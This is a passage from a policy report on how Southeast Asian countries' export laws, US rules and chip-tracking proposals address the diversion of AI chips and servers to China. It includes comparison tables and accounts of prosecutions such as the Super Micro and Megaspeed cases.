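Indonesia still has strong general powers over exports. PwC traces the government's authority to Article 38 of the 2014 Trade Law, and another article of that law allows export bans on national security grounds. According to Rajah & Tann's *Indonesia Revises Export Framework*, the Trade Ministry can already require exporters of certain goods to obtain an export permit, register as exporters or provide a surveyor's report. A surveyor's report could be useful for AI servers, because an independent inspector could record their serial numbers before they left the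 country.

The ministry can also change these rules quickly. According to Luther's *Indonesia Recalibrates Export Controls and Advances Digital Licensing Reform* (2026), the ministry issued two regulations on 17 March 2026, one on licensing and one on banned exports, and both took effect on 1 April. Indonesia could probably require a permit for AI servers in the same way, without waiting for parliament to pass a full strategic trade law. It would need officials who could judge an end user and a technical definition of the servers, and the existing system was not designed for either.

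Customs officers could then hold shipments at the border. SSEK's *Indonesia Tightens Export Controls with New Finance Ministry Decree* explains that a 2025 decree formalised their power to stop banned exports, such as certain wood products, minerals and tin. The decree also covers exports from special zones, which matters because Batam is a free trade zone. Another regulation lets the Trade Ministry suspend, freeze or revoke export permits, but RRI's *Trade Ministry Issues Regulation to Tighten Export Oversight* (2026) presents it as a way to protect domestic supply. Revoking permits would also not affect server exporters who don't need them.

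For now, customs can act if an exporter lies about the cargo or fails to declare it. It has little legal basis for stopping accurately declared servers whose invoice names the real Chinese buyer. No Indonesian investigation into the diversion of AI chips is publicly known.

### Vietnam's chip threshold

Vietnam has the region's most explicit control on AI chips outside Malaysia. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 259/2025/ND-CP on strategic trade control* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025 and covers export, temporary import for re-export, transit and transhipment. The decree describes the controlled processors only in general terms. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Circular 30/2026/TT-BKHCN* (2026) added the details in June 2026 and lists integrated circuits with a TPP above 6,000.

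Vietnam calculates TPP in almost the same way as BIS, so an H100, at 15,832, is far above the limit. But Vietnam's threshold is higher than the main American one of 4,800, and some chips fall between the two. Nvidia's L40S, a data centre chip, performs 733 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second:

733 × 8 bits = 5,864 TPP

On that figure, BIS controls the L40S but Vietnam does not. However, the circular tells exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and Nvidia also advertises 1,466 trillion operations with sparsity. BIS would ignore that figure, but it would give 11,728 TPP and put the chip on Vietnam's list. The circular does not settle which figure counts.

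The tariff code is a more serious problem. Vietnam requires a licence only when a product matches the list in its tariff code, description and technical specifications. The TPP entry covers two codes for integrated circuits, 8542.31 and 8542.39. But AI servers are normally shipped under heading 8471, for computers, and the boards that carry AI processors usually fall under the codes for computers or their parts. The circular lists computers under 8471 only if they can withstand extreme temperatures or high radiation, or are specially designed for missile modelling.

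A bare H100 processor leaving a Vietnamese packaging plant would therefore need a licence, but a server containing eight of them apparently would not. The United States avoids this problem by listing servers separately, under 4A090. Vietnam could fix it by adding the server codes to its existing entry for total processing performance (TPP).

Vietnam may not need to amend the list to cover AI servers. Article 4 of the decree lets the Ministry of Industry and Trade require licences for other goods when necessary to meet bilateral treaty commitments. The ministry could use that power if Vietnam made a binding promise to Washington about AI servers. The article's catch-all clause also requires a licence for unlisted goods when information suggests they will be used for weapons of mass destruction, or when the end user is on Vietnam's list of designated entities.

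Vietnam's paperwork has the same focus on weapons. Each applicant must provide a written commitment from the importer or end user that the goods will not be used to make weapons of mass destruction or go to a designated entity. A developer in Shenzhen training a commercial language model could sign this truthfully, and Vietnam would not be able to determine from it whether the shipment complied with American law.

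Vietnam has also divided the work among many offices. The science ministry has delegated its licensing to provincial governments, which must report the licences they grant to the ministry and to customs. A provincial official who consults no other ministry may have seven working days to decide on a complete application, which is little time to investigate who owns a Chinese buyer. Licence holders must keep records for at least five years and report their trade annually, so investigators would still have documents to examine later.

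No Vietnamese investigation into AI chips is publicly known. The detailed chip entry was only six months old in early December 2026, so the lack of cases is little evidence of how Vietnam will enforce it.

### The Philippines' broad law

The Philippines is the only large economy in the region where a local company can still import advanced AI chips without a US destination licence, so its own law could matter more if traders look for new routes. That law, the Strategic Trade Management Act of 2015, is one of the broadest in Southeast Asia. It covers export, import, transit, transhipment and re-export, along with services such as brokering, financing and transport. It also covers "reassignment", the transfer of an imported strategic item to a different end user, which resembles an in-country transfer under the EAR.

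In the Philippines, the Strategic Trade Management Office in the Department of Trade and Industry runs the strategic trade control system. A catch-all clause covers unlisted goods linked to weapons of mass destruction. The office can also follow a listed item after it arrives, which Malaysian law does not provide for with AI chips.

The Philippines is also limited by its list of dual-use goods, which it modelled on the European Union's. Older editions of the EU list measure computers by 64-bit speed. Under such an edition, an H100 server would probably need a Philippine permit and a B300 server would not. If the Philippines adopted the EU's 2025 additions, it could cover AI chips directly and apply all of the act's controls to them. No Philippine prosecution or investigation over AI chips is publicly known.

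### Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar

Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have no comprehensive strategic trade laws. Cambodia's 2009 law banning nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons gives it some basis for stopping goods meant for such weapons, but doesn't create a general licensing system for dual-use electronics. Laos and Myanmar rely mainly on ordinary import, export and customs laws, with separate rules for some dangerous materials.

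Their officials can punish smuggling and false customs declarations, and general trade laws may let a ministry restrict a product by order. But a company that accurately declares AI servers for export to China is unlikely to need a strategic permit in any of the three countries. Laos and Myanmar also share land borders with China, so servers that reached them could enter China without passing through another country's port.

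Suppliers need a BIS licence to ship chips to any of the three countries, which should limit the number that arrive lawfully. Once servers are in Vientiane or Phnom Penh, though, BIS would depend on local officials whose own law gives them little reason to monitor the machines. None of the three governments is publicly known to have opened a chip investigation.

### Export-control clauses in US trade agreements

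The United States has used treaties to seek some of the cooperation that local laws do not provide. On 26 October 2025 it signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia and Cambodia. These deals combine limits on US tariffs with commitments on market access and economic security. Indonesia signed a similar agreement on 19 February 2026.

The Malaysian agreement bears most directly on AI chips. Malaysia promised to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology, to align with US unilateral export controls, and to prevent its companies from undermining those controls by supplying what American companies may not. The Cambodian and Indonesian agreements contain similar commitments.

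"Align" could mean that Malaysia must license every shipment that BIS licenses and refuse those that BIS would refuse. It could also be read more narrowly, in which case the permit Malaysia introduced in July 2025 might already be enough, because it gives officials a chance to stop American AI chips from leaving. The broader reading is hard to reconcile with Prime Minister Anwar's statement in December 2026 that Malaysia would not extend American conditions to Chinese companies making chips there.

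The signed agreements take effect only after each government completes its domestic procedures and notifies the other, which Malaysia had not done by early 2026. The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling weakened the bargain because relief from those tariffs was a large part of what the partners were getting. Unless a government has since completed the remaining steps, its export-control clause is a political commitment that does not yet bind it under the agreement.

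Malaysian police could not arrest an exporter under a treaty clause alone, even one in force, because a treaty does not become part of Malaysian law until Malaysia legislates for it. Criminal courts in the other countries would also need a domestic offence. If a partner failed to pass the necessary rules, the United States could complain, raise tariffs or tighten its own chip controls, but the exporter would not have committed a new local crime.

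Thailand and Vietnam made weaker commitments. On 26 October 2025, each issued a joint framework with the United States that mentioned cooperation on export controls but left the binding text for later negotiation. The Philippines announced a tariff deal in July 2025, but no published text set out export-control duties. Laos and Myanmar had no comparable agreement by early 2026.

### The region's laws compared

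The last column of the table is based on each country's own law, so a shipment that breaks only the EAR counts there as a legal gap. The enforcement column covers only publicly known AI chip cases. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Country | Legal basis | AI chips listed? | Transit covered? | Catch-all clause? | Enforcement on record | US destination licence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
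| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 | Not by TPP; some servers by 64-bit speed | Partly | Yes, WMD | Five people and six companies charged; cases pending | Yes, unless buyer is US-headquartered | Legal gap: honest export of servers below the 64-bit limit |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 and 2025 directive | Permit required, but not on the main list | Yes | Yes, WMD; basis for the chip permit | Police inquiry reported; no known prosecution | Yes, unless buyer is US-headquartered | Enforcement gap: few import records to check exports against |
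| Thailand | Trade Controls of WMD Act 2019 | Some computers by 64-bit speed; no licence required yet | Only when officials identify a WMD risk | Yes, WMD, triggered by official information | None known | Yes, unless buyer is US-headquartered | Legal gap: licensing covers nuclear items only |
| Indonesia | Trade and customs laws; no general strategic trade law | No | No general control | No | None known | Yes, unless buyer is US-headquartered | Legal gap: honest export of AI servers |
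| Vietnam | Decree 259/2025 | Yes, chips above 6,000 TPP; apparently not servers | Yes | Yes, WMD and designated users | None known | Yes | Legal gap: servers fall under other tariff codes |
| Philippines | Strategic Trade Management Act 2015 | Depends on the edition of the EU-based list | Yes | Yes, WMD | None known | No | Legal gap if the list tests only 64-bit speed |
| Cambodia | 2009 weapons law; customs law | No | No general control | No general clause | None known | Yes | Legal gap: no dual-use licensing system |
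| Laos | Trade and customs laws | No | No general control | No general clause | None known | Yes | Legal gap: no dual-use licensing system |
| Myanmar | Trade and customs laws | No | No general control | No general clause | None known | Yes | Legal gap: no dual-use licensing system |

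## How prohibited use of rented chips can be detected and punished

Suppose a Malaysian operator in Johor imports 1,000 H100s in early 2027 under a US destination licence. The customs declaration is accurate, and all 125 servers are in the building named on the licence. Six months later, a newly formed Singapore company rents the whole cluster and gives a developer in Shenzhen access to it. The developer can now use about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit of 12 million, and nobody has applied for the licence that section 744.24 requires.

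The shipment was lawful when it arrived, so a customs inspection would have found nothing wrong. The breach came months later and involved only data on a network. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, gives a similar example of a processor in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

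Investigators therefore need information from the companies that sell, house and run the machines. The table shows what each source could add in the Johor case.

| Method | What it can show | Who holds the information | Duty to disclose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's customer checks | Tenant's name, owners and payments | Data centre operator | BIS can demand EAR records; no known local duty to report tenants | Front companies and resellers that lie |
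| Supplier due diligence | Buyer, site and expected customers | Nvidia and server makers | US authorities can compel American suppliers | Tenants who arrive after the sale |
| Reports to BIS | Declared shipments and licence applications | BIS | US law requires them | Later tenants and unlicensed deals |
| End-use checks and audits | Whether the declared machines are present | Inspectors and the operator | Abroad, BIS needs cooperation | Who is using the machines remotely |
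| Location verification | A chip's approximate position | Nvidia or another verifier | US law does not yet require it | Who is using the chip remotely |
| Usage records | Which account used how many chips, and when | Cloud operator | BIS can demand EAR records; local police generally need a suspected local offence | The company behind a false account, and often the content of the work |

### What operators and suppliers can learn about tenants

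The operator is in the best position to notice the Singapore reseller. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year, which is a lot for a new company with no product or staff. The operator can ask who owns the company, where the money comes from and who will log in. If the answers make a Chinese user highly probable, the operator has knowledge of that user under the EAR's definition.

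The operator has limited information about who owns a customer, though. Singapore companies must report who ultimately controls them to a central government register, but only public agencies can search it. An operator in Johor has to rely on the public list of shareholders, which may show a nominee, and on whatever the customer chooses to provide.

Chip suppliers have more leverage because operators want their next shipment. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia wants to know who each neocloud's customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI processors. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

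Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This test is much looser than the one in the November 2026 rule. If revenue is proportional to chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's requirement, although the legal limit without a licence is 757.

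US authorities can subpoena customer lists from Nvidia far more easily than from a Malaysian operator, because Nvidia is in California. But a list drawn up before delivery would not include a tenant that arrived six months later. Nvidia would have to ask the operator for an updated list, and its commercial interest in keeping good customers may make it reluctant to do so. The same is true of server makers.

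### What reaches BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives licence applications and, for shipments to American-owned buyers in the five listed countries, reports from the seller. The November 2026 rule also amends the parts of the Export Administration Regulations on special reports and record-keeping, according to BIS. The sellers' reports concern shipments, so BIS should learn from them who received a server, but not necessarily who rented it later.

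BIS also learns of violations from tips and from companies that report their own, which usually lowers their penalty. In the Johor case, the operator might come forward if it discovered the Shenzhen developer. The reseller would have no such incentive, since it arranged the deal.

BIS had no reliable way even to know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* US authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can reveal when a shipment goes to the wrong place, but they would have shown nothing wrong with the Johor servers, which arrived at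 their intended destination.

### End-use checks and inventory audits

BIS checks some buyers before it grants a licence and visits others after delivery. On these visits, an officer checks the serial numbers of the machines in the building against the invoice and asks what the machines are for. BIS officers posted abroad do much of this work, with help from embassy staff and agents who fly in.

An audit can detect missing servers by checking a random sample. If 50 of an operator's 1,000 servers are missing and an inspector asks to see 50 at random, the chance that at least one of those is missing is more than 90 percent. This works only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers and the operator has no time to bring machines back or borrow replacements.

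The same audit in the Johor case would find all 125 servers. To detect prohibited use, the inspector would also have to ask for customer contracts and billing records, then work out who owns the customers. The inspector would need local cooperation to enter the building.

BIS can respond to a refused check by restricting the company's supplies. It can add a company to the Unverified List if it cannot confirm that the company is a genuine end user, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can do this if a host government has blocked a check for 60 days, and can move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. A company may therefore lose its supplies because its government blocked a check.

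Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could help the United States verify how AI chips are used there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). If those checks cover tenants as well as serial numbers, they could uncover a case like the one in Johor.

### How chips can report their location

Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since the signal cannot exceed a known speed, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

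maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within two milliseconds:

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a signal from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip cannot pass for one in Johor unless someone copies its key to a device near Johor. For this reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing replies as harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise.

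Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but central Johor Bahru and northern Batam are both less than 20 miles from central Singapore. A check could miss servers moved between these three places, even though each move would be a reexport.

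CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that this method, backed by physical inspections, would be the most robust and feasible form of location verification. The method would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention.

CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having a third party certified by BIS run the servers that hold the data. If each owner reported on its own chips, a smuggler could stop reporting. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran the system, because it would be checking its own customers.

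Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customer sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes joining the monitoring programme as a condition for official partner status. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

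Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm, which has a hub in Malaysia, would "by all means" adopt the software if it helped customers get approval. Honest operators therefore have a reason to install it. Stopping the software creates a gap in reporting that Nvidia can investigate, although a gap may also mean that a server is broken or under repair.

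None of these location checks would detect the tenant in the Johor example, because the chips would be in Johor. The chips' health readings would show only that they were in use.

### Usage records held by cloud operators

An operator renting out 1,000 H100s has to record which account has which machines, and for how long, to bill its customers. Those records are enough to calculate a customer's TPP. Combined with ownership information, they come closest to showing whether someone has broken section 744.24.

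Login records can help identify the real user. If the Singapore reseller's account receives most of its connections from Shenzhen at the start of the Chinese working day, the operator has good reason to ask who is using the chips. The developer could hide this by routing its traffic through a server in Singapore, but support requests, payment records and the names on staff accounts may be harder to disguise over many months.

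The records contain less information about what the tenant is doing. A customer that rents whole machines usually controls the software on them, and an H100 can encrypt data while processing it so that the operator cannot read it. The operator can still measure electricity use and network traffic. A large training job tends to keep many chips working in step, while a public chatbot's workload rises and falls with user activity. These patterns can suggest how the chips are being used but don't prove it, which makes the exemption for recommender systems difficult to police.

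Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company must hand over records it controls to US prosecutors who have a warrant or suitable court order, even if the records are in Malaysia. BIS can demand that a Malaysian operator without a US office hand over records the EAR require it to keep, normally for five years, but BIS cannot easily enforce the demand.

An operator whose Chinese tenant predates the rule could also argue that the EAR does not cover the tenant's bills unless there is a new transfer.

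### How much BIS can check

No current count of BIS officers in Southeast Asia, or of the AI chip checks they have completed there, is publicly known. Figures from before the November 2026 rule give a rough idea of scale. In 2023 and 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 staff in total and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia from Singapore. In fiscal year 2023, BIS completed around 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts.

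Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. An officer who visited one each week would need more than two years to see them all. That estimate leaves out sites in Thailand and Indonesia and the time needed to check who owns each tenant. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained" and the task of cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible". "Almost impossible" overstates the difficulty, because a few good leads can be more useful than hundreds of routine visits. Singapore, for example, opened its fraud case on an anonymous tip.

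BIS therefore depends heavily on companies to find problems. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a Commerce Department that is putting more emphasis on enforcement while engaging less with industry. Because the rule's terms are still unclear, an operator that cannot get an answer about linked data centres may guess wrong, and one that fears punishment may be slow to ask.

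### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that his bill covered chips under export control entries 3A090 and 4A090 and would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. For rented chips, the reporting duty could matter more than the tracking if "unauthorised use" includes use by a prohibited tenant.

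The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The bill's definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets Commerce choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce could use only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

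Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound in practice, because an operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. Commerce could require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules, since the quoted definition does not prevent them.

Chipmakers have disagreed about whether the tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an MIT Technology Review interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.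 Its plan for Fleet Intelligence, announced less than three weeks later, supports his account at least on basic location checks.

CSET advises letting companies try different methods at first and having BIS choose among them after a test period. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise focuses on methods that governments could introduce within about a year. The committee's flexible wording fits that approach, but it could also let Commerce accept a weak method such as a company's own written assurance, which Newsroom America listed among the options.

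The text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The House had not voted by 9 December, but a vote was possible that week. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

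The bill would also cover renting. Chris McGuire, the former official who wrote about sales to Chinese subsidiaries, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, traces the language to Senator Dave McCormick. The licence requirement should remove the doubt about whether BIS can act against existing tenants. Martin reports that Nvidia has asked Congress for this kind of statutory backing.

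BIS could use location tracking to find servers that had left Johor. Licensing authority over remote access would let it punish someone for providing computing power to users in Shenzhen from servers that had stayed in Johor, but it would still have to learn who the tenant was.

### Penalties for companies

The easiest penalty for BIS to impose is to refuse an operator's next licence. A Johor operator needs a licence for new chips, and BIS can refuse it without winning a court case. The restrictions that BIS threatens after the February deadline would work in much the same way.

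BIS can go further and put a company on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company the items that BIS specifies, often everything subject to the EAR, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Megaspeed is already on the list, but while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, a listed company can start again through a new subsidiary.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in transactions under the EAR. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order without holding a hearing first. Even without an order, companies may not knowingly service a chip after an unlawful transfer, so an operator could lose repairs and technical support for the machines it already has.

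Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil fine per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 1,000 H100s in the Johor example are worth $30 million, the maximum for one violation would be $60 million. That figure assumes the transaction is valued by the hardware involved. An operator might argue that the relevant transaction was a change of use with no sale, and that the rent is a better measure of its value.

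Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines for many EAR violations without proving intent. But section 744.24 depends on knowledge, so BIS would still need emails, contracts or ignored warning signs as evidence to fine the Johor operator. The reseller that arranged the access would be easier to fine.

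A US indictment has limited effect on a defendant who stays in Southeast Asia. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so prosecutors would have a better chance if the defendant had also lied to a supplier, which could be fraud in both. Indonesia and Vietnam have no extradition treaty with the United States.

Refused licences and blacklisting probably worry operators more than fines do. A company with no American assets might never pay a fine, but it cannot run an AI data centre for long without new chips. The threat is weakest against front companies, which plan to use one shipment and then close.

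### Consequences for governments that tolerate evasion

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The consequences it lists depend on different legal powers, some of which are easier to use than others.

Commerce could quickly add a country such as the Philippines to the destination licence. For Malaysia or Singapore, which are already on that list, BIS could tighten the review policy or lower the country's standing in the EAR. Taking Singapore out of Group A:6, for example, would remove privileges that apply to many goods besides AI chips, which would also hurt companies that had never bought a processor.

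Under a 1962 trade law, BIS can investigate whether imports of a product threaten national security, but the president decides whether to restrict them. Malaysia and Singapore export large quantities of electronics to the United States, so the threat of import restrictions is serious, but imposing them would also raise costs for American buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may impose temporary export prohibitions on foreign persons involved in evasion. This would let the bureau cut off a network of resellers during an investigation without penalising the country where they operate.

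BIS's introduction to the rule does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that learns of a prohibited tenant and protects it would surely qualify. It is less clear whether Malaysia tolerates evasion by having no law against such tenancies or by failing to look for them. A published standard would give governments specific requirements to meet, such as answering BIS requests within a set time.

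American officials have not treated Singapore as an offender. On 1 December, two weeks after BIS cited an unacceptable risk of diversion there, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026) reports that he cited Singapore's record of working with Washington to protect sensitive technology. The two governments have also agreed to keep communicating about current investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). This is an improvement, as there were earlier complaints about limited American help.

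### What local governments can do about cloud services

No Southeast Asian government is known to have a power like section 744.24 to require a licence based on a tenant's nationality and the amount of computing power it rents, though several regulate cloud companies for other reasons.

Malaysia has required cloud providers to hold a communications licence since 2022. Vietnam brought cloud and data centre services under its telecommunications law in 2025. Singapore's Parliament voted in 2024 to extend cybersecurity duties to major cloud and data centre providers. Indonesia goes furthest on access to information, with a 2020 regulation that requires online service providers, including cloud companies, to register and give authorities access to systems or data for supervision and law enforcement.

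These rules mostly cover security, reliability and unlawful content. An Indonesian investigator might be able to obtain a cloud company's customer records, but a Chinese developer training a model in Batam would not be breaking any known Indonesian rule on who may rent the chips. Police in Singapore or Malaysia can seize records when they suspect fraud, which could expose a reseller that lied to its supplier.

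Modestly changing existing licences would help more than copying the American rule. Malaysia could make it a licence condition that cloud providers identify the ultimate parent of any customer renting more than a set number of AI chips and keep the records for inspection. Prime Minister Anwar has been unwilling to exclude Chinese tenants on Washington's behalf, and this condition would not require him to. It would at least give investigators in the Johor case the name of a parent company to start from.

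## Evidence that chips have been smuggled through the region

Courts have tested little of the evidence that AI chips reach China through Southeast Asia. The largest case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion. One defendant has pleaded guilty, one is awaiting trial and two are fugitives. Most other evidence consists of untested charges, official suspicions, press investigations and statistical estimates.

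A guilty plea or conviction establishes what one defendant did. A charge means that prosecutors think they can prove something, but the defence has not yet answered it at trial. Officials may base a suspicion on intelligence that nobody outside government can check. Reporters may have genuine documents that leave out the most important fact, such as where a server is now. The largest numbers on this subject are estimates, which are only as reliable as their assumptions.

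### US prosecutions with a Southeast Asian link

*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. It does not list the cases or give the number of convictions. At least five US prosecutions from 2025 and 2026 involve Southeast Asia as a buyer's location, a transit point or a false destination.

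| Case | Southeast Asian link | Hardware | Grade and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York, 2026 | Buyers in the region, including Megaspeed | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; charges against three others |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2025 | Thailand allegedly named as a false destination | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Owner and company pleaded guilty; charges against two others |
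| Florida group, 2025 | Alleged transit through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s exported; H100 servers and 50 H200s stopped | Charges against four people |
| ALX Solutions, California, 2025 | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | At least 20 shipments | Charges against two people |
| Thai purchase case, 2026 | Thailand allegedly named as a false destination | Attempted order worth about $170 million | Charges against three people |

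The Texas case needs separate grades for what has been admitted and what is only alleged. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling in October 2025, but Hsu's plea does not prove that any chips passed through Thailand. The Thai link comes from a charge against another defendant, whom prosecutors accuse of using buyers who lied about where their customers were.

The Florida charges describe a physical route through the region, but the number of chips is small. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992, just above the main American threshold. The 400 A100s that prosecutors say reached China had about as much computing power as 126 H100s.

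In the California case, ALX Solutions declared shipments to freight forwarders, which arrange transport and rarely use the goods themselves. Prosecutors allege that the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the forwarders. Such payments are often better evidence of the real buyer than the shipping address, but they do not show where the chips ended up.

### The Super Micro case

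In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Super Micro, the Californian server maker: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and former contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The prosecutors alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants had helped send many of them on to China. They also alleged that the conspirators had set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

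In the March indictment, prosecutors valued the servers diverted during a few weeks in April and May 2025 at $510 million or more. The $2.5 billion figure, which is often the only one in press reports, was the buyer's total purchases. Prosecutors now allege a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), but they have not proved that amount in court.

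On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated shipments to China. The Straits Times reports that the indictment describes his electronics company as affiliated with Megaspeed and the Chinese military. Shao, Liaw and Chang face charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

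Sun pleaded guilty in October. His plea is the strongest public evidence that a large smuggling operation used buyers in the region, but it doesn't prove the other defendants' guilt or the full value of the servers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives.

Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. If it did, the servers diverted in April and May probably went through a different buyer or reached Megaspeed indirectly. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the diversion was carried out "including on behalf of" Megaspeed and its customers, which also implies that others were involved. The full $2.5 billion therefore should not be attributed to Megaspeed.

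### The charges over 917 servers

Shi Bingzhe, 34, is the fifth defendant in Singapore's server fraud case. He was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and that Shi faces one charge for each transaction.

Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000. Those penalties match the ones in Singapore's main money laundering law, the Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act. The case against Shi depends on the earlier fraud case, because the servers are criminal proceeds only if Aperia obtained them by crime.

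In the wider case, the servers allegedly went from American server makers to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Police have not said publicly where each of the 917 servers went after that. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, from Tom's Hardware, calls them "917 smuggled servers" in its headline. That goes further than the charges, on which a court could convict Shi without finding that any server reached China.

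If every server held eight AI chips, the total would be 7,336, but police have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

### What Megaspeed ordered

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, used to run it. Reuters obtained internal records covering 110 contracts, deposits, loans and other entries from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion.

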